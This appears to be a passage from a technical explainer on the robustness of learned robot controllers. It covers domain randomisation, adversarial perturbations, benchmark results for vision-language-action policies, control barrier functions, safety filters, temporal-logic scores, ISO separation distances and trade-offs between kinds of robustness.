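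Domain randomisation is the more common approach. The designer chooses a range of simulator settings, such as masses, frictions, textures and camera positions, and a distribution over them. Training then minimises the average cost across settings drawn from that distribution. Suppose the fast controller damages 1 percent of parts in the ordinary setting and 6 percent in a hard one. If a tenth of the training runs use the hard setting, its average cost is 0.9 × 1.99 + 0.1 × 6.94 = 2.49, which is still lower than the slow controller's. The hard setting would have to make up more than about 20 percent of the runs before the slow controller had the lower average cost. A rare but serious condition can therefore have too little weight in the average to change which controller training favours, even though the designer included it in the simulator.

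Neither randomisation nor the robust objective protects against changes that the designers did not include in training. Randomisation is much easier to apply to a large neural network because it needs only a simulator and more computing time, whereas the robust objective requires a search for the worst distribution at every stage of training.

### Deliberate perturbations

A stricter version of the same idea assumes the worst possible measurement errors. The controller receives yₖ + δₖ instead of yₖ, where the errors δₖ are chosen to raise the cost as much as possible while each stays below a stated size.

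Measurement errors chosen to cause harm do more damage than random errors of the same size. For example, a controller might remove 5 percent of a joint's measured deviation at each step. If every measurement is wrong by 0.1 degrees in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the joint typically strays by about 0.016 degrees. If the error always points the same way, the joint settles 0.1 degrees off, about six times as far. A test with random noise is therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

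In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested 20 learned controllers in simulation, including controllers for walking robots and an F-16 fighter jet. They perturbed the physical state, as a bump in the ground or mild turbulence might, and counted how many of the perturbed states led the controller to violate a safety condition. For one walking robot, 0.90 percent of random perturbations led to a violation, compared with 14.54 percent of those chosen by a guided search. For the jet, the figures were 0.01 and 2.60 percent. The guided search had a higher violation rate than random sampling for all 20 controllers.

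Designers can build such a search into training. In *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020) train two neural networks against each other. The first controls a cart that balances a pole while following a moving target. The second sets the target's position and the track's friction to make the controller's safety score as low as possible. In ten-second runs from 1,000 random starting states, the trained controller always stayed within its safety limits. A conventional robust controller failed in a few cases, although its low sampling rate may have put it at a disadvantage. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their method gives no worst-case guarantee. The second network is also trained, so it may not have found the most harmful conditions.

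### Tests of robot policies

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, where several models succeed in about 95 percent of runs or more. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran ten such models while changing one condition at a time. These are success rates, in percent, for four of them:

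| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Lighting | Background | Object layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 71.8 |

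The four models are nearly equal in the first column but differ widely in the second. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but that description does not fit all of them. Some tests moved the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, and others moved it up to twice as far away.

A camera on the robot's wrist accounts for part of the pattern, because it moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of runs. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to nearly zero. Under changed lighting, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost 27 percentage points, compared with 11 for the version with one. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which also rely on the external view alone, lost 50 to 72 points.

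**Lighting.** Physical robots have mostly coped well with changes in light, possibly because their cameras compensate. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations of a small arm putting a ball in a basket. Each policy made ten attempts at about 520 lux and ten at about 45 lux. They succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. However, the front camera's images were only 3 percent darker in low light and the wrist camera's 19 percent, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. Because the policies' input changed so little, the experiment provides little evidence about how they would handle dark images. It was also too small to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate.

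*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation* reports a similar contrast between light and viewpoint on a physical robot.

*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested one policy on five tasks, with ten trials each. Dimming the room from about 300 to 27 lux lowered success from 98 to 92 percent, and all of the loss came from one task. Rotating the camera by about 13 degrees lowered success to 22 percent.

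**Camera and layout.** Simulation results on cameras are similar. In *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of runs across large changes in light, but successful runs often required the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position. An external camera could move further without harm. The evidence on clutter conflicts. Several of the models that Fei and colleagues tested performed almost as well with extra objects on the table, but in the physical tests in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), such distractors reduced performance the most and lighting changes the least.

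These models cope less well when the target object is moved. Fei and colleagues found large drops in performance when they displaced it, and concluded that the models had memorised positions. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), swapping the positions of two objects reduced success to 0 percent on all five tasks, and further training by reinforcement learning made no difference.

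Newer models have beaten many of the 2025 scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent overall on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 69.6 percent for the best of the ten original models. Its model scores 96.2 percent when the starting pose changes, while none of the original ten passed 50 percent in that condition on the full benchmark. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for it. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty with camera changes to the separate vision network that compresses each image before the rest of the model uses it. Their model has no such network, and its action component can use early stages of the visual processing. Its gains are particularly large under camera changes and image noise, though the researchers caution that differences in pretraining and size may account for some of its advantage.

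More varied training data also helps, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues retrained one model on over 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent under camera changes, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent when starting poses changed. The same software generated the training and test variations, so these results are stronger evidence that randomisation works for changes the designer chose than for other changes.

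An average success rate can hide changes in how a policy behaves. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one policy on four long household tasks, pairing each run under changed conditions with an unchanged run from the same starting state and random seed. Under one camera change, the success rate stayed the same, although 8 of 80 runs had a different outcome. A stronger camera change and a slight blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points, but the blurred runs failed at the first stage of the task nearly twice as often as the runs with the stronger camera change. Wang and colleagues selected these four tasks from 16 because the policy already did well on them, so the results don't describe its performance on household work in general.

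A controller that handles each change in conditions separately can still fail when the changes occur together. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) applied six kinds of change to six policies, first one at a time and then all together, in 62,400 runs. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one from 13.5 percent of starting configurations. From another 13.75 percent, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Because these two groups are nearly equal in size, the averages differ by only 0.25 percentage points.

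Some of these reversals could be luck. Cowling accidentally ran one policy twice in similar light, and it succeeded 7 times out of 10 each time, but the outcomes matched at only 6 of the 10 ball positions. Sawada and Kasahara repeated their tests with new random seeds for the three policies that use randomness, and the rates of reversal changed by less than 3 points. This doesn't rule out luck, because a policy that succeeds by chance would also produce steady rates. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't use randomness, however, so its own random choices cannot explain its reversals.

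### Stop or recover

If training can't cover every condition, the system needs a way to respond to new ones. Many methods detect a shift from training conditions and then abstain, which means the learned controller stops making decisions and a person or a fallback mode takes over. Lin and Lee (2025) argue in *Monitor and Recover* that this approach is too cautious because many shifts do no harm, frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the alarm, and inaction can itself be dangerous when nobody is there to help.

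The lighting tests support part of their case, and together with the other physical test they show that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its consequences. A detector that measured room light would have stopped Cowling's arm when the light changed elevenfold, even though the change had no measurable effect. A detector that compared colours might have stopped it in normal light, because those images differed more in colour from the training images than the low-light ones did. In the other physical test, a camera rotation of 13 degrees ruined most of the tasks.

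Lin and Lee propose monitoring safety directly and recovering where possible. Their example monitor predicts the system's path, puts an interval around the predicted safety score, and keeps adjusting that interval based on recent errors. Under any shift in conditions, the method guarantees how often the interval will contain the true score in the long run, but it can still miss a particular dangerous moment. In simulated driving, it caught most violations in time.

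There is less evidence for recovery. Lin and Lee's example applies a sequence of image corrections, such as removing noise or evening out contrast, to bring each image closer to the training data. This restored some of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost, but Lin and Lee report no test of it inside a control loop. The method also addresses only sensor shift, not mechanical changes such as a worn gearbox.

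Xiong and colleagues tested a way for controllers to recover. A learned detector flags states that resemble those found by their search, and a second policy, trained only for safety, then takes over. They report success rates between 82.6 and 100 percent for this defence. However, the detector is also a learned classifier, so it can misclassify states when conditions differ from training.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the machine can stop safely. The arm at the bench usually can, and a false alarm delays production by a few seconds. An aircraft in flight or an exoskeleton in the middle of a patient's step cannot. If the learned controller abstains in such a machine, another controller has to take over under the same conditions.

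### Skill without the right goal

A controller can also remain fully skilled when conditions shift but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose that during training the sound parts are always in the left tray and the damaged ones in the right. A policy that learned "take the sound part" would earn the same reward as one that learned "take the part on the left". If a technician swaps the trays, the second policy will still fit parts accurately, but the parts will be damaged. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the two policies act differently only in situations missing from that data.

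When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it did with the instruction on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. They then changed the requested object, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, with both in view. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The models therefore tolerated reworded instructions at least partly because they ignored the instructions.

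It is less clear whether these models pursued a wrong goal. A policy with the goal of fetching the soup should follow the soup to a new place. But performance also dropped sharply when objects were moved, which fits a memorised movement better than a misplaced goal. Moving the soup and requesting the sauce in the same test would help separate the two explanations. An arm with the wrong goal would follow the soup, while one repeating a memorised movement would reach for the soup's old position.

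Either way, the usual safeguards can miss the fault. The images resemble those used in training, so a shift detector is unlikely to raise an alarm. Both objects are within the arm's permitted workspace, so a safety monitor may not flag the action. To catch the error, someone has to compare the object the arm picked up with the one the operator requested.

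## How is the distance to a dangerous state measured?

The knocked arm in the earlier example was stable, yet its gripper swung 10.24 centimetres and could hit a hand 10 centimetres away. To rule such motions out, engineers first specify which states they accept. They choose a function h of the state that is positive inside the acceptable region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The safe set is then

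C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }.

For the gripper, h could be 10 − p, where p is its displacement towards the hand in centimetres. During the swing, h falls from 10 to 5, 2, 0.4 and then −0.24, so the gripper leaves the safe set at the fourth step. h is still positive at the third step, but the gripper is already moving too fast to stay in the safe set. A useful safety rule therefore has to limit how h changes from one step to the next.

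### The barrier condition

The control barrier condition limits the share of the remaining margin that a single step may use up:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(xₖ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Suppose the arm's distance from the edge of its safe set is h = 0.5 m, and γ = 0.2. Then h must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 m after one step, 0.32 m after two and 0.256 m after three. If the arm moves as close to the edge as allowed at each step, it approaches by 10 cm, then 8 cm, then 6.4 cm. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative if it started at zero or above. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves this using only the recursion from one step to the next.

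According to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the parameter γ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. With γ = 1, the arm could use up all 50 cm in one step. With γ = 0.2, h may fall from 10 to no lower than 8 in the first step. The knocked gripper's h falls to 5, so it breaks the condition three steps before it leaves the safe set.

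A function h is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Plain distance often fails this test, because motors change a machine's speed and only then its position. Suppose an arm can brake at 2.5 m/s² and is moving towards the edge at 1 m/s. It needs 1²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.2 m to stop. If the edge is 0.15 m away, the distance is positive, but no command can keep the arm inside. A better choice is h = d − v²/(2 × 2.5), where d is the distance to the edge and v is the speed towards it. This subtracts the stopping distance and gives −0.05 m here, so the state counts as unsafe.

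This h also shrinks the safe set by excluding states from which the arm would cross the edge. Barrier functions usually exclude some harmless states as well. According to *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motor racing, the set that a barrier function protects is generally smaller than the largest set in which the machine could be kept safe.

### Disturbances and sampling

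If a disturbance can lower h by up to 0.05 in one step, the controller in the example must plan for at least 0.45 to be sure of reaching at least 0.4. In general, if a disturbance can lower h by up to ε in one step, the planned next value must be at least (1 − γ)·h + ε, where h is the current value.

This allowance reduces the working space. At h = 0.25, the controller must plan for 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it may not move the arm any closer. The controller therefore never deliberately moves the arm into the last 25 cm before the edge, a distance equal to ε/γ. With γ = 0.1, this distance would be 50 cm.

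Without the allowance, the guarantee is weaker by the same distance. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a result of this kind for controllers designed on a simplified description of the plant. If the description's error at each step is bounded, the system stays within a larger set, whose edge is where h equals minus the error bound divided by γ. In the example, the arm could end up 25 cm outside its safe set. At h = −0.25, the condition only requires the arm to plan for h = −0.2 at the next step, and a disturbance can push it back to −0.25. A small γ keeps an undisturbed arm further from the edge, but it lets a disturbed arm return more slowly.

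Both calculations need a reliable value for ε, which some methods estimate from data. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so no fixed allowance covers it, and the designer can only give a probabilistic guarantee. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) addresses such random disturbances.

The machine also moves between checks. At 1 m/s and 50 commands per second, an arm travels 2 cm between commands and could cross the edge of the safe region and return undetected. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) bounds how much the condition can change within one interval and adds that amount to the requirement, so that safety holds throughout the interval.

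### Safety filters

A safety filter applies the barrier condition to the output of a learned controller. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action, and the filter computes

uₖ = the action u closest to the proposal for which h(f(xₖ, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(xₖ).

The filter leaves a proposal unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does. Suppose again that h = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, and that the action is the distance the arm moves towards the edge in one step. A proposal of 3 cm passes unchanged. The filter cuts a proposal of 15 cm to 10 cm, or to 5 cm if it has to allow for the disturbance of 0.05.

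The proof concerns h and f and doesn't depend on how the action was proposed, so nobody has to analyse the neural network. This makes filters attractive for learned controllers. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the closest action is often a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. However, the filter needs f to predict the next state, and engineers have only a nominal model of f. Engineers who trained a policy without a model because they lacked a good one will also lack one for the filter.

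*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out that filters of this kind, which make the smallest change to the current action, also ignore how that action affects the corrections needed later. If the arm has to fetch a part from behind a worker, the filter lets it approach in ever smaller steps until it barely moves. An early detour might have needed less correction overall.

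The corrections can also cause a self-induced shift by moving the arm into states that may be absent from the learned controller's training data. The filter still enforces its condition there, but the controller's proposed actions may be poor, and the arm may stop making progress.

### A score for a whole run

Barrier functions give a margin at each moment, but many requirements concern a stretch of time, such as "the arm must slow down within three seconds". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a limit, and can be combined using "not", "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until". The last three can be limited to a time interval.

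Every requirement in this language has a score, ρ, for a given run. The statement "the distance is more than 0.2 m" has a score of the distance in metres minus 0.2. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. A positive score means the run met the requirement, and a negative score means it didn't.

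If the requirement is "always stay more than 0.2 m from the person", a run with measured distances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.26 and 0.4 m exceeds the 0.2 m limit by 0.7, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.2 m. The smallest of these margins is 0.06 m. The run would still meet the requirement if every true distance were up to 5 cm shorter than the measured one, but not if they were all 7 cm shorter.

Researchers call ρ the robustness of the run, which gives the word another meaning. ρ measures how narrowly one recorded run met a requirement, without any change to the machine or its surroundings. To avoid confusion, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls ρ a satisfaction value.

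The lowest value also does not show how long the danger lasted. An arm that spends an hour 26 cm from the worker has the same score as one that comes that close once.

A further problem arises when a requirement combines quantities with different units. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a cart that balances a pole, where the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the centre must both stay within limits. Suppose that the limits are 0.2 radians and 2 metres, and that two controllers have these margins at their worst moments:

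| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in angle | 0.10 rad (5.7°) | 0.08 rad (4.6°) |
| Margin in distance | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Score with angles in radians | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Score with angles in degrees | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Score with each margin divided by its limit | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Controller A scores better when angles are measured in radians, and controller B scores better when they are measured in degrees, even though the carts' motion is the same. The sign of the score doesn't depend on the units, so both controllers pass either way. But if someone ranks controllers by score, or trains one to raise it, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Dividing each margin by its limit solves this, but it treats a pole halfway to its limit as being as serious as a cart halfway to its limit. Whether that is right depends on what happens when each limit is broken.

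### How much change a requirement survives

The score describes a run on one plant. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues use it to define a broader property, specification-based robustness, which is how far the plant can depart from its nominal model before the controller breaks a stated requirement. They describe the plant by parameters, such as the cart's mass and the force that pushes it, and write a deviation from the nominal values as δ. The controller is robust to δ if every possible run of the changed system has a score of at least zero. Its robustness is the largest set of deviations for which this holds.

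This resembles Freiesleben and Grote's definition, with the requirement as the target and the plant's parameters as the modifier. One failed run excludes a deviation, however unlikely that run is.

Nobody can compute this set exactly for a neural network and a complex plant. The set can have any shape, and each deviation in it would need a proof that covers every run. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues therefore search for counterexamples, preferably small ones, because small deviations are more likely to occur in use. The search has two layers:

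1. The upper layer proposes a deviation, such as a cart 20 percent heavier than normal.
2. The lower layer simulates the changed system from many starting states or with many inputs, looking for the run with the lowest score.
3. The upper layer uses that score to choose its next deviations, moving towards small ones that still cause a violation.

For both layers they used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidates from a distribution and gradually shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the better ones. They compared this with an upper layer that chose deviations at random. They ran each kind of search three times per controller, and each run could try 100 deviations. They normalised deviations to the range of each parameter. On this scale, the largest violations in the two-parameter tests lie about 0.7 from the nominal plant.

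Five of the systems had both a conventional and a learned controller. The table, compiled from their results, gives the smallest deviation that either method found to cause a violation, and the share of the 300 random deviations that caused one.

| System | Smallest violation, conventional | Smallest violation, learned | Random deviations that fail, conventional | Random deviations that fail, learned |
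|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.38 | 0.26 | 9% | 22% |
| Lunar lander | 0.03 | 0.03 | 24% | 33% |
| Cruise control | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.3% | 18% |
| Water tank | 0.06 | 0.30 | 36% | 30% |
| Engine fuel control | None found | None found | 0% | 0% |

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues observe that the conventional controllers had larger safe regions and higher scores, and name the first three systems as examples. In the water tank, however, the conventional controller failed at a much smaller deviation than the learned one, and slightly more often under random deviations. Because each system had only one controller of each kind, the results could also reflect how well each was tuned. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues say that the comparison was not their main aim and needs further investigation.

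The shape of the safe regions may matter more. As the deviation grew, the conventional controllers' scores often declined smoothly, while the learned controllers' scores could drop suddenly. The learned cruise controller's score fell abruptly at one value of the leading car's maximum acceleration, and the learned water tank controller's score went straight from positive to negative at one inflow rate. An engineer can estimate where a steadily declining score will reach zero. If the score can drop suddenly, a good score at one deviation is weak evidence of a good score at a slightly larger one.

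A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, because either layer can miss the worst case. A deviation can also be large on the distance scale while the cart behaves almost as before, for example when the cart's mass and the pushing force both increase.

*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, renamed the property "tolerance" and improved the search. The group reasoned that a learned controller overfits to the plant it trained on, so the more the plant changes, the less the controller's worst run should resemble its worst run on the nominal plant. The new search measures this similarity and uses it together with the score. In one example, two deviations of a simulated car had almost the same size and nearly equal scores, 0.130 and 0.125, but similarities of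 0.900 and 0.995. The first deviation's lower similarity suggests that searching in its direction is more likely to find a violation.

They tested this on learned controllers for six systems. The added measure led to smaller violating deviations in four systems and larger ones in two. Separating the search into two layers made a clearer difference. A conventional tool that combined the deviation's size and the score into a single objective found no violation for the lunar lander in three runs of 10,000 simulations each. With the same budget, the two-layer search found one at a distance of 0.026, and the added measure reduced this to 0.020. A developer who relied on the conventional tool could have concluded that the lander tolerated every deviation in the range, although it failed very close to its nominal conditions.

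### The protective separation distance

Factories use a more direct margin for robots that work near people. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines the protective separation distance in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. It is the smallest distance allowed between any dangerous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace, and it can be fixed or vary over time. In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot applications, the calculation is in an annex that forms part of the requirements. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) confirms that the formulas moved there from the earlier specification. The distance is a sum of six terms:

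S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates the sum for a small robot arm moving at up to 0.3 m/s. The arm takes 0.08 seconds to react and another 0.15 seconds to stop, and a person's hand moves towards it at up to 0.8 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 |
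| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.080 |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | Assumed | 0.020 |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.020 |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 0.35 |

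More than half of the total comes from the person's movement, which the robot's designer cannot control. The assumed hand speed is therefore the most important number in the table. The specification's value for hand speed is 1.6 m/s if nobody monitors the person's speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Doubling the assumed speed to that value raises the distance from 0.35 to about 0.53 m.

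Published distances are hard to compare because researchers treat the terms differently. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives 0.236 m for a robot moving at 5 m/s, less than for the much slower arm above. That robot reacts in 4 milliseconds, but the figure also leaves out the person's position uncertainty and the intrusion distance, which depend on the sensor. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses half the robot's top speed to represent the robot slowing down as it stops. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* omits the stopping distance because its framework is meant to keep the robot from having to stop.

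In a real cell, the distance may define a zone where the robot stops, inside a wider zone where it slows down, as in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). It can also define a safe set, with h equal to the current distance minus S_p. A barrier function for a moving arm must depend on speed as well as position, and this h does because S_p includes the stopping distance.

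Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, build a filter on a similar idea. Their h is the smallest distance there would be between the person and the robot if the robot started an emergency stop now, minus a fixed minimum of 0.25 m. They compare it with the usual rule, which assumes the person walks towards the robot at a constant 1.6 m/s. With their settings, that rule limits the robot to about 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away and stops it at 0.49 m. In a 15,000-second simulation, a robot under the usual rule completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, while one with a simple barrier filter completed 994. The simulation replayed the same recording of a person's movements for every controller, so the person could not react to the robot.

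The higher output depends on a prediction of the person's movement. Parma and colleagues assume that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop and rely on the minimum distance of 0.25 m to cover any error. A stop from 0.56 m/s takes about 0.38 seconds. If the person accelerated by 3 m/s² more than predicted during that time, they would come an extra 21 cm closer, using up most of the minimum distance. The controller updates its prediction 500 times a second, but that helps only while the robot can still brake earlier or harder.

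### Wrong measurements and wrong safe sets

Barrier functions, temporal-logic scores and separation distances all use a measured state. Suppose that, in the run that scored 0.06 m, the sensor reported 0.26 m when the true distance was 0.18 m. The true score would then be −0.02 m, a violation, but the calculation would still give a pass. A safety filter using the same sensor would keep the measured distance within its limits while the true distance fell below them.

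The terms Z_d and C are meant to cover sensor errors, but they work only if the sensor detects the person. If a neural network fails to detect a worker in unusual clothing, an engineer can't express that error in centimetres and add it to the sum. This kind of failure is a distribution shift, and it can defeat a filter even when the filter's mathematics is correct. Parma and colleagues use a radar sensor alongside the camera to check the person's position, which helps as long as the two don't fail together.

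Delays also reduce the margin. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that reaction times must reflect the software's worst-case execution time and possible hardware faults. If a network usually takes 0.05 seconds to find a person but occasionally takes 0.25, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers an extra 32 cm in the slow case, so a margin based on the typical time would be too small.

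Even with perfect measurements, h covers only the dangers that somebody included. Parma and colleagues' simple filter protects the person but doesn't limit how far the robot may leave its path, and they warn that an evasive movement could hit fixed equipment or confuse the worker. Their second controller therefore also limits how far each joint may deviate from its planned position. It reduced the average deviation by 63 percent in simulation and by about half on the real robot. When the robot cannot satisfy both limits, the controller brakes as hard as it can and, if the stop takes the arm too far from its path, temporarily relaxes the path limit. The designers had to decide in advance that hitting equipment was less harmful than hitting a person.

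## Can a controller be robust in one sense and fragile in another?

Yes, and a machine with a single state is enough to show it. Let x be the machine's deviation from its target. Without control, the deviation grows by 20 percent per step:

next x = 1.2·x + b·u + w

Here u is the command, b is the strength of the motor, with a nominal value of 1, and w is a disturbance. The controller is u = −k·x, where the gain k sets how hard it corrects. Substituting gives

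next x = a·x + w, with a = 1.2 − b·k.

The table compares gains of 1.2 and 0.5 for a hypothetical machine. The figures are original calculations, not published results.

| | k = 1.2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a with the nominal motor | 0 | 0.7 |
| Motor strengths b for which the loop is stable | 0.17 to 1.83 | 0.4 to 4.4 |
| Factor by which b can rise or fall | 1.83 | 2.5 |
| Largest disturbance that keeps x between −1 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
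| Variance of x if b = 1 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Variance of x if b falls to 0.5 | 1.56 | 10.3 |
| Variance of x if b rises to 1.7 | 3.40 | 1.14 |

The loop is stable if a is between −1 and 1, so b·k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. For safety, the machine must keep x between −1 and 1. From the edge of that range, the next deviation can be as large as |a| plus the size of the disturbance, so the largest tolerable disturbance is 1 − |a|. The variances are calculated as 1/(1 − a²), which holds for independent noise with a variance of 1.

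The gain of 0.5 has the larger stability margin, but the gain of 1.2 tolerates disturbances more than three times as large. If the motor's strength, b, shifts, the gain of 1.2 has the lower variance when b is below about 1.41, and the gain of 0.5 has the lower variance when b is above it. The safety ranking can also reverse. At b = 1.7, the gain of 0.5 tolerates disturbances of up to 0.65, compared with 0.16 for the gain of 1.2.

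The disturbance limit depends on the current value of a, while the stability margin depends on how much a changes when the motor changes. With k = 1.2, a starts at zero, as far as possible from instability in both directions, but it changes by 0.12 for every change of 0.1 in b. With k = 0.5, a starts closer to instability but changes less than half as much for the same change in b.

Low robustness in one sense doesn't always bring high robustness in another. A gain of 0.66 lets the motor's strength rise or fall by a factor of 3.3 and tolerates disturbances up to 0.46, so it is more robust than a gain of 0.5 in both senses. The two senses trade off only for gains between 0.66 and 1.2, where tolerating larger disturbances always means tolerating less change in the motor's strength. Before blaming a trade-off for a controller's weakness, an engineer should check that no other controller is better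 in both senses.

### Which properties imply which

Even with the nominal motor, stability, safety and good average performance are separate properties. The table gives a counterexample to each simple implication and a weaker statement that holds for this machine.

| Claim | Counterexample | What does follow |
|---|---|---|
| A stable loop is safe | With k = 0.5, a constant disturbance of 0.4 pushes x to 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 | x stays within some limit, though perhaps not within 1 |
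| A safe loop is stable | With k = 2.2 and no disturbance, x alternates between 0.9 and −0.9 forever | The loop is stable if it stays safe under every disturbance up to some positive size |
| A stable loop performs well on average | With k = 0.21, the variance is about 50 | The variance is finite |
| A loop that performs well on average is stable | One motor in a hundred is too strong, as described below | A finite long-run variance on one plant implies stability on that plant |
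| A loop that performs well on average is safe | With k = 1.2, a disturbance of 3 at one step in 1,000 gives a mean square of only 0.009, but x leaves the safe range every time | x is outside the range for at most 0.9 percent of steps |
| A safe loop performs well on average | With k = 2.2, the mean square stays at 0.81, while k = 1.2 removes the deviation in one step | The mean square is at most 1 |

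The average over a randomised simulator gives rare conditions little weight, so it can also hide instability. Suppose that 99 motors in a hundred have the nominal strength and one has a strength of 1.92. With k = 1.2, the strong motor gives a = −1.1, and the loop is unstable. After ten steps from rest, its variance is about 27, but the average over all hundred motors is only 1.26. The gain of 0.5 stabilises every motor but has a higher average variance, 1.95. A developer who ranks controllers by average variance after ten steps would therefore choose the one that fails on one machine in a hundred. After 50 steps, the variance with the strong motor is about 65,000, which is large enough to make the instability visible in the average.

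The weaker statements also need conditions. They assume a linear loop, and the statement that safety under disturbances implies stability also assumes that the safe range is bounded on both sides. If the only danger is a wall on one side, an arm that keeps accelerating away from it is safe but unstable.

### Accuracy against robustness in perception

Theory shows that some controllers face an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Many machines estimate their state from a camera, and the designer must decide how much to trust it. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies this choice for linear filters, which correct a predicted state by a fixed gain times the difference between the camera's reading and the prediction. The paper defines a filter's sensitivity as the rate at which its mean squared error grows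 as the camera becomes noisier.

In the simplest case, the position changes at random at each step with a variance of 1, and the filter estimates it as K times the camera's reading. If the camera's error has variance R, the mean squared error is

(1 − K)² + K²·R,

and the sensitivity is K². These are the calculated errors for three filters when R rises from 0.1 to 2.5:

| Filter | Error at R = 0.1 | Error at R = 2.5 |
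|---|---|---|
| K = 0.91, the optimum for R = 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.07 |
| K = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
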